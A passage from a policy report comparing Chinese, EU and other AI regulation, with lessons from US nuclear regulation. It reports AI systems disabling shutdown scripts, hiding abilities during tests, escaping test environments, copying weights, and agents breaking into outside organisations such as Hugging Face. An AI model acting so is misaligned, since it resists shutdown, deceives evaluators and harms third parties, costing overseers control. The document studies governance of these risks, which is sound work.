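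The Interim Measures make the company responsible for whatever its model produces. Answers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite people to overturn the socialist system. Other duties, such as preventing discrimination and protecting personal data, would be familiar in Europe. Since September 2025, separate rules have required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. According to a University of Cologne blog, CAC and four other agencies issued AI companion rules in April 2026 that treat emotional dependence as a distinct risk.

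Content control also keeps out foreign competitors. The Measures let authorities block foreign services that break the rules. In February 2023, before the Measures existed, regulators told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms.

### What officials relaxed in 2023

CAC had published a much stricter draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023. A comparison with the draft text in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows what changed in three months:

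| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt unless the company offers a service to the public |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Answers | Must be "true and accurate" | Developers take "effective measures" to make them more accurate |
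| Training data | Developers ensure that it is accurate | Developers work to improve its accuracy |
| Forbidden answers | Prevent repeats within three months, for example by retraining | Act promptly, retrain and report, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines where other laws set none | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

No developer could have guaranteed true answers, because language models sometimes produce false statements. Dropping that demand made the law possible to obey. The fines mattered little, since the maximum was only about $14,000. Officials kept the stronger penalty, an order to suspend the service, along with algorithm filing, labelling and the duty to uphold socialist values. They relaxed rules that hindered engineering while keeping political control.

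They also added encouragement for industry. The final version calls for "tolerant and cautious" supervision and for independent innovation in chips, which the draft did not mention.

The research exemption is the most important change for frontier risk because, under these Measures, a company can train a very powerful model and use it internally without an assessment.

### Zhang's account of strategic leniency

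Zhang, a law professor, argues that China regulates AI leniently on purpose. She borrows the idea that laws have "expressive powers", meaning they influence people by sending signals and coordinating behaviour, apart from any punishment. In her view, the Interim Measures do little to protect the Chinese public, but they signal to investors, ministries and local governments that Beijing wants the industry to grow, and they help organise the supply of data and computing power.

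Zhang gives several reasons for this leniency. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt its own interests. American chip controls have made it even less willing to burden developers. The economy was weak in 2023, and the harms AI had caused did not yet threaten social stability. Zhang expects leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but warns that regulation could lag behind the technology, leading to accidents or even disasters.

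Developers also can't assume that today's light supervision will last. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises a pattern Zhang sees in Chinese regulation, in which a relaxed phase is followed by a sudden crackdown and then another relaxed phase. Alibaba and Tencent, for instance, grew with little interference until regulators imposed antitrust penalties in 2020.

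The changes to the 2023 draft support Zhang's account. They made China's final rules lighter than the draft, but that doesn't show the rules were lighter than America's. Zhang herself describes the security assessment as a licensing requirement and wrote in 2024 that no other country had one for such services. An American company could launch a chatbot at home that year without filing anything comparable, while Baidu had waited about six months for approval of ERNIE Bot. Her claim of an advantage over European companies is therefore more convincing than her claim about American ones.

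Strict rules may still be compatible with lenient enforcement. CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope* describes enforcement as lax until a company or its product challenges the Communist Party's control. The approval process has certainly not kept the market small, since China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited by Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

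Zhang's article also predates many of the current rules. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang Linghan, 2026) describes a pattern of quick, targeted rules that respond to problems people can already see. This works for deepfakes or emotional dependence on a chatbot, where early cases do limited damage and regulators can learn from them. It works much less well when the first case could be a catastrophe.

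### Self-reliance and open weights

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping linked AI to national self-reliance and called for a concentrated national effort to master advanced chips and basic software. In the same speech, he asked for faster legislation and a system of risk warnings and emergency response. The State Council's AI Plus programme, published that August, aims to spread AI through the economy, with AI agents and smart devices reaching more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Such targets make adoption as important as having the best model, and give officials a reason to avoid rules that would slow ordinary businesses.

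Rivalry has also changed what officials count as a safety risk. In September 2026 the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a new edition of its risk guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. Its list of AI's inherent risks includes false answers, poisoned training data, and the use of export controls by "certain countries" to cut others off from chips, software and services. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a programme to replace Nvidia chips can count as AI safety work.

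The day before, State Security Minister Chen Yixin had warned that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Some American officials had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos in the spring, but they could restrict its developer. China can only strengthen its own defences or build comparable models.

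These texts present development and security as goals that a government should pursue together. None of them makes the American version of the race argument, that safety rules should be lighter so that the country can win. TC260 does rank the two goals in one sentence, but officials can cite it for either, because it calls innovation and development the "first priority" and describes risk prevention as the starting point and purpose of governance.

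Open-weight models help China compete even though it has fewer chips. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), the commentator Zhou (2026) presents Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as a Chinese alternative to closed American models. Zhou says they cost far less to run than similar American models, in some cases less than a tenth as much. Companies abroad that build products on these models give China influence without using Chinese data centres.

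Chinese developers also promote open weights as useful for defence, because security teams can inspect and adapt the models. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because more restricted American models had been less useful.

TC260 acknowledges the familiar drawbacks of open weights but also criticises closed models because outsiders find it hard to audit their safety mechanisms. Official support for open weights may be limited for frontier models. In an essay for the New York Times, Hsu urges Washington not to answer a Chinese move on advanced and unreleased models with "a ban of its own". The phrase suggests that Beijing has begun to restrict access to some of these models.

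### Loss of control becomes an official concern

TC260's first framework, published in September 2024 under CAC's guidance, said officials could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition considered a sudden leap in intelligence and added "preventing loss of control" as a governance principle. The third edition describes actual incidents in which models disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests and broke out of test environments into real systems. It also warns that AI systems have begun to improve themselves at an accelerating pace, which humans might fail to predict or control.

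The framework is guidance from a standards committee, not a law. But CAC and other agencies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. Under these guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Under its standards, developers may hire outside assessors, and researchers are expected to test open models.

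Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises, which are no more binding than those of American companies. Zhipu signed the international commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. That December, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic pledges that included testing their models and setting up safety teams.

A national law could change that. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China will accelerate basic, comprehensive AI legislation") reports no draft or deadline. The justice minister had already promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation. Wang also announced laws to secure the supply of data, computing power and algorithms, so the planned laws are meant to promote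 the industry as well as restrain it.

### What the *Qiushi* essay reveals

The strongest official language came two weeks later in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing (2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that humans did not expect and even threaten human survival.

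The passage is one part of a long essay on international governance. Qing also accuses unnamed countries of turning AI into a security issue and of cutting the global supply chain with repeated export controls. Qing proposes that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would be a slow way to deal with a threat to human survival.

It is unclear how much the essay reveals about policy. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that, in Matt Sheehan's judgement, no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion, and the essay does not call for slowing down. The translation is also debatable, since some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

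Qing calls for laws, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The same wording appears in TC260's third framework and in Zhong's (2026) July commentary on the Hugging Face hack, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Xi had used much of it in April 2025. The shared wording is good evidence of an approved position that lower officials can safely repeat, so these texts do little to show that several institutions became worried independently.

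The warning about human survival goes further than that standard wording, although TC260 had already listed dangers to human survival among those that require prompt action. Eleven days after the essay appeared, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What real challenges does global AI governance face?"), so the editors evidently stood by it. The warning makes it easier for Chinese officials to discuss extreme risks openly, but it does not oblige developers to do anything.

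### Two opposite claims about China

Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control in 2024 and issued guidelines for agents two months before the Hugging Face hack, without waiting for American restraint. This record counts against the claim, made by some people outside China, that it would ignore safety if others slowed down. The Party also has its own reasons to care about safety, since it could not control an AI system that had escaped human control.

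But China's concern about safety doesn't mean it is willing to slow down. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and none of the official texts contains a proposal to limit training or AI that improves itself. If the American government slowed its own developers, it could reasonably expect China to keep its existing rules, but not to slow down in return.

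China already regulates public chatbots more strictly than the United States does, at least on paper. Officials can demand details of the training data, require an assessment before launch and suspend a service afterwards. For catastrophic risk, the evidence suggests that the United States is stricter. California's SB 53 binds large developers, while the comparable Chinese texts are mostly guidance. Strict content control also doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Chinese content rules apply to Z.ai's public services, yet its GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten attack-building tasks.

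Chinese regulators could probably close this gap faster than Congress. They already assess chatbots before release and could add tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But to reach models that companies keep for internal use, the planned AI law would have to narrow the research exemption that officials introduced in 2023.

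## What can the EU, the UK and other countries regulate?

China and the United States can give orders to the companies that build frontier models. Most other governments can only set conditions for selling those models on their territory. The EU is in the strongest position among them because it has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers, a market no large developer wants to lose. But European companies and public services rely mostly on American models, American-designed chips and American cloud providers, so an EU ban on a model would deprive European businesses of a tool they use as well as reducing the developer's sales.

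Europe controls one vital supplier, since the Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. But refusing those machines to the factories that make chips for American AI companies would also cut off Europe's own chip supply.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act goes further than any law on frontier models in the United States. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to models released since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Every developer has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

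Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above its compute threshold, have four more duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control among the large-scale harms.

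A code of practice published in July 2025 turns these general duties into procedures. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each new model's risks by the time they release it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights, and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

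The AI Act is weaker than a licensing law because developers don't need approval before they release a model. The Commission acts after release, by demanding changes, ordering a withdrawal or imposing a fine. The fines are large enough to matter. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to 3% of it, or $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

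### The first enforcement test

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, with extra questions for models with systemic risk. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests.

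OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating both companies after their agents broke into outside organisations during tests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. Among other things, the AI Office wants to know whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

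People disagree about how well the reporting worked. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face hack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, "EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement"). But Commission officials, who were in a better position to know, told Reuters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

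The Act may not cover these incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told Constantin that this exemption covers the tests. The Commission can answer that the duty to reduce systemic risk applies throughout a model's life, which under its own guidelines begins with the first big training run. The exemption also leaves out "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose, so an agent that gets loose on the internet by accident may not count. If the exemption does apply, Europe has much the same gap as China for models that are not yet on the market. A court may have to decide, unless the EU first amends the law to cover tests that harm outsiders.

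### What the Digital Omnibus changed

While the Commission was preparing to enforce these rules, it was trying to lighten the rest of the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. They said that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. That September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report had made competitiveness the EU's main economic theme, called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

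In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, one of ten packages meant to simplify EU law (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*). Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). It became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The table relies on the law itself, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, and a summary by the law firm Cooley.

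| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | From August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | AI Act's high-risk rules | Machinery law, with equivalent requirements to follow |
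| Apps that make fake nude images of real people | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |
| Systemic-risk duties for frontier models | Since August 2025 | Unchanged |

The law's stated reasons for the delays are mostly administrative. The technical standards that companies need to prove compliance were late, and many national authorities were not set up on time. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point. These are real problems, since companies can't easily comply with standards before they are written. The law refers to competitiveness mainly in connection with companies that face two sets of rules for the same product.

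The Omnibus did not change the articles on systemic risk, even though the company heads had asked for a pause there too. One likely reason is that few European companies would have gained from a pause. The high-risk rules affect banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe, while the frontier duties affect a few developers, most of them American. The Omnibus comes closest to weakening the frontier duties by removing the Commission's power to make the code of practice generally valid across the EU through a formal act of approval.

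The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over the biggest developers. With some exceptions, the office now has sole responsibility for AI products, such as ChatGPT, that are built on their maker's own model. It can inspect the maker's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties if the maker defies its orders. So the EU's push for competitiveness has mostly benefited companies that use AI, and has left its rules for frontier developers about as strict as before.

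### Does the Brussels effect work for frontier AI?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions for it. The market has to be large, and the regulator has to be both able and willing to set strict rules. The rules have to target something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers. Finally, making a separate version for Europe has to be impractical or too expensive, so that companies follow the European rule everywhere.

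Frontier AI meets the last condition only in part. Training is so expensive that a developer will normally build one model for the whole world. If EU law leads it to test that model for dangerous abilities or protect the weights from theft, customers everywhere benefit. But a developer can easily change the release date, filters or available features for one region. The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for testing and security, and weak for conditions on release.

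Companies have already kept some AI products out of the EU for a time. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next models that handle images there because of an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, though it released them elsewhere. Apple held back its AI features on European iPhones until 2025. These disputes were about data protection and competition law, so they don't show that safety duties drive products away.

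The power to set conditions of sale is of little use against a dangerous model that isn't for sale. Withholding a model from Europe doesn't protect Europe from it, because a criminal in another country can use it to attack a European bank. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU sought access to Claude Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June.

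American trade policy puts pressure on another of Bradford's conditions, the regulator's willingness to set strict rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Stan reports another tariff threat after the EU fined Google in July 2026. Such pressure can work, as it did when Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The AI Office nevertheless started enforcement on schedule and questioned two of America's most important AI companies. That is a good sign for its independence, but questioning companies is the mildest step it can take, and a billion-euro fine would test that independence much more.

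### Is regulation why Europe fell behind?

European politicians who want lighter rules often point out that the EU has no company to match Google or OpenAI. In "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation" (2024), Bradford mostly blames causes other than digital regulation, such as shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and a market still divided by language and national law. A start-up in Lisbon can't expand across Europe as easily as one in Boston can across America. The timing supports Bradford's argument, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant when the GDPR took effect in 2018.

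The main objection is that regulation can widen a gap it did not cause. "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. European start-ups with little capital are less able to afford compliance than large American companies.

But the GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including someone writing an app at home. The AI Act's closest equivalent is its high-risk rules, which the Omnibus delayed. The duties for frontier models apply only to developers who can afford enormous training runs, so the app study is weak evidence against them. These duties could still discourage a European company from trying to reach the frontier, though the cost of chips is a much bigger obstacle.

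### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Britain has one of the world's best testing bodies in AISI but no frontier AI law. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly for fear of making Britain less attractive to AI companies. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. But Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, and he hopes to agree them through a "Manchester Compact", according to Business Quarter's "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (December 2026).

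Britain has less bargaining power than the EU because its market is much smaller, and AISI depends on companies' goodwill for early access to models. These are stronger reasons to avoid inventing a demanding set of British rules than to have no rules at all, because most leading developers have already promised the EU that they will test their models and report serious incidents. Britain could require the same reports at little extra cost to developers, and a legal right to test models would make AISI less dependent on their goodwill.

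Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act directs companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harm and give guidance, but it sets no fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines support for industry with some binding duties. Developers that use more than about 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model have to assess and reduce its risks. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large American developer would probably still comply, but to protect its reputation rather than to avoid such a small fine.

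### When Washington switched the models off

In June 2026 foreign customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a decision in which their own governments had no part. Their regulators had planned for dangerous models and could do little about the loss of a useful one. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model but cannot make it keep supplying one. British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to an article from CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, but this did not protect British users' access. The article concludes that governments that build their operations on American frontier AI are at the mercy of Washington.

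Some Americans drew a similar lesson. Since July 2025 the Trump administration had been running a programme to help American companies sell complete AI systems to allies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that suddenly cutting off foreign access to America's best models showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist also quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, thought the shutdown might be a one-off. In India, Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as part of a trend towards more control, which makes AI sovereignty a more pressing question.

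Hoefer may be right, since both models were back within three weeks. But a hospital or ministry that uses AI every day has to plan for the chance of another interruption, and even a short one could do a lot of damage at the wrong moment.

### Buying independence

The EU already wanted its own computing capacity before June. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres). In November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe now plans seven of them for about €30 billion (Xinhua, "EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team"). Later that month the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030.

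These plans are modest by American standards. All seven sites together would cost less than Epoch AI's estimate for a single one-gigawatt data centre, and less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a year at its current rate. The sites are unlikely to give Europe a developer that can match the leaders, but they could run existing open-weight models for hospitals, companies and public agencies if American services became unavailable.

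Europe would still have to buy most of the chips from Nvidia, and the United States could refuse to export more. But chips already in Europe are much harder to take away than access to an online service, so owning them would give Europe years instead of hours to respond to a cutoff.

Public computing capacity could help regulators in two ways. It would make a threat to ban a model more believable, because European businesses would have an alternative. If companies train large models in Europe, officials will also have legal power over the site as well as the product. Public capacity would help much less with testing, where a shortage of experts is a bigger problem than a shortage of chips.

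Governments that fund AI developers may then protect them from regulation. In November 2023, when the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models that most AI products build on, and wanted codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral's interests to consider, and Germany had Aleph Alpha's. Mistral lobbied against strict rules and later signed the letter asking for a pause. The final Act still included binding duties, and Mistral signed the code of practice, so having national champions weakened the political will to regulate but did not eliminate it. But neither company was then the product of a €30 billion public programme, and governments may be more protective of companies that are.

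If the EU spends the money on a centre built around one developer, officials will find it harder to order that developer to withdraw a model. Renting computing time to many universities, start-ups and public agencies instead would mean that no single company's failure embarrasses the politicians who paid for it. The AI Office already promotes European AI as well as enforcing the law, so the Commission should at least give decisions about funding and enforcement to different people.

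## What does the history of nuclear technology show?

From 1954 to 1975, a single American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then moved safety regulation to a separate body. By that time, the United States had tried to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, failing in 1946 and partly succeeding in 1963.

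### One agency, three jobs

Congress created the AEC in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that the act put weapons and secrecy first and kept private companies out. (They wrote as historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work.)

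Eight years later the Cold War produced the opposite policy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors and required the AEC to encourage the new industry while protecting the public from radiation. Energy forecasts showed no urgent need for reactors, but officials feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would get ahead. In 1953 AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would align with Moscow if the Soviet Union won. David Sacks's hope that the world will run on American AI technology rests on similar reasoning.

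These duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be sure it could run there safely. But the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already said he would attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group resolve the safety questions before it started the reactor. One commissioner, Harold Vance, admitted that they would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor. In 1966 part of the reactor's core melted, though nobody was hurt.

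### The Price-Anderson bargain

Companies also worried about paying for an accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage per reactor, and General Electric said it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless Congress provided more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government coverage and capped the industry's liability for one accident at the combined $560 million.

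Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. An AEC study that year put the property damage from the worst accident at up to $7 billion, and $560 million would have covered 8% of that. The act guaranteed victims some money, and Congress could add more, but a company that will never pay for most of a disaster has less reason to prevent one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including one that treats nuclear liability law as a precedent for AI catastrophes. An AI law could require insurance, as the act did, without such a low limit.

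Anderson also used the bill to reform the AEC, adding clauses that established the expert committee in law, made its reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. Lawmakers could try attaching similar requirements to measures AI companies want from Congress, such as faster permits for data centres.

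### The emergency cooling dispute

In the late 1960s utilities ordered reactors of up to about 1,100 megawatts, although the Atomic Energy Commission and the industry had experience only with plants of 200 megawatts or less. In a reactor that big, a melting core might break through the containment building, which engineers had treated as the last line of defence, so safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods an overheating core with water.

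Researchers at an AEC site in Idaho tested emergency cooling in late 1970 and early 1971 on an electrically heated model core that was nine inches long, compared with 12 feet for a real one. They let the normal cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core.

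The AEC had already moved money from safety research on existing reactors to a new type of reactor it was eager to develop. It now tried to keep the test results from the public and even from its overseers in Congress, partly because utilities were pressing for faster licences. In June 1971 it issued temporary cooling rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Critics forced it to hold hearings, which lasted 135 days and revealed that the agency's own experts disagreed about the rules.

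The AEC's engineers may have been closer to the truth than this suggests. The model was a poor imitation of a real reactor, the temporary rules made some plants run at lower power, and the final rules were only slightly different. In 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water, the emergency system started as designed, but the operators then cut its flow to a trickle. But the AEC had hidden the evidence, so people had little reason to trust its reassurances.

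### What the 1974 split fixed, and what it cost

James Schlesinger, who took over the AEC in 1971, told the industry to stop expecting the agency to fight its political battles, but this did not restore public trust. In the 1950s, congressional staff had advised against a separate regulator because it would struggle to recruit qualified people. By 1974, critics wanted one to improve safety, and President Nixon wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of the two new agencies to January 19, 1975. The NRC took over regulation, and an energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development and weapons.

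After that, officials responsible for developing nuclear power could no longer easily overrule the regulators on safety. But the NRC still missed warning signs. Before about half the core melted at Three Mile Island, similar faults had occurred at other plants, and nobody had put the reports together. After the accident, the NRC opened an office to study such reports and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The split also left the government's own weapons plants outside the NRC's authority.

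Critics say the split created a regulator with no reason to care whether reactors were built. In Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the economic and geopolitical harm caused by its caution. Utilities have ordered very few reactors since 1978.

The timing suggests that the split did not cause most of this. Under the AEC, reviews of construction applications had already lengthened from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970. During those years the regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each employee had more than four times as much work. After a pause following Three Mile Island, the NRC licensed over 40 reactors in nine years. Its new safety rules added to costs, but a combined agency would also have had to respond to the accident.

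Trump's order is partly restoring the AEC's double role. It directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to change the licensing rules. In October 2026 the NRC made it easier for its reviewers to rely on earlier design approvals by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, which develop reactors themselves. A month later it narrowed the work of the expert committee that Anderson had strengthened, limiting it to important safety questions, such as those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technology (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). Some of these changes may be sensible, since a committee has limited time. But the government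 is loosening the separation for much the same reason that it combined the roles in 1954.

### Knowledge as a state asset

The 1946 act also created a category of secrets called "restricted data". It covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel for power, unless the AEC released it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it was secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even a private scientist, whereas other government secrets begin when an official classifies them. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 because companies could not build reactors without the data.

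Secrecy protected the American lead less than its supporters expected. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a widespread belief that the Soviet Union could build the bomb if it learned a single "atomic secret". Scientists replied that the basic physics was already public and that industrial capacity mattered more. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, approved an official account of it in August 1945, thinking the account would be of little use to Moscow. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. The Soviet Union also had spies inside the project, and it tested a bomb in August 1949.

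Nobody knows how much longer the Soviet Union would have taken to build a bomb if secrecy had been tighter, or how much sooner it would have succeeded without any. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that even wartime security would not keep rivals far enough behind to leave much time for last-minute AI safety work. The AEC's secrecy also spread beyond weapons to information such as the experts' doubts about the Detroit reactor. Governments have a strong case for protecting model weights, but that does not justify hiding what safety testers find.

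### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed to put atomic energy under international control. Its advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would fail. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and all the plants that could help make a bomb. Inspectors would not have to work out what a country's uranium plant was for, because having one would break the rules. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

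Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the UN in June. Baruch said the choice was between "the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He added swift punishments for violators that no country could veto, and left uranium mining to private companies. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage. If the process broke down halfway, the United States would have learned much about Soviet resources and still have its bombs.

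The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with the United States destroying its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in practice ended the plan.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an early, serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe are more sceptical. They write that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda, and that Stalin was already committed to his own bomb. They also doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to attack the Soviet Union, and American generals such as Curtis LeMay favoured striking before the Soviets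 had a bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe infer that fear of a technology such as AI can turn radical proposals into official policy, with support even from people who think mainly about national power. But that support can disappear quickly, and cooperation is risky for whoever offers it. They warn against relying too heavily on one case, especially one in which the Soviet side is poorly documented.

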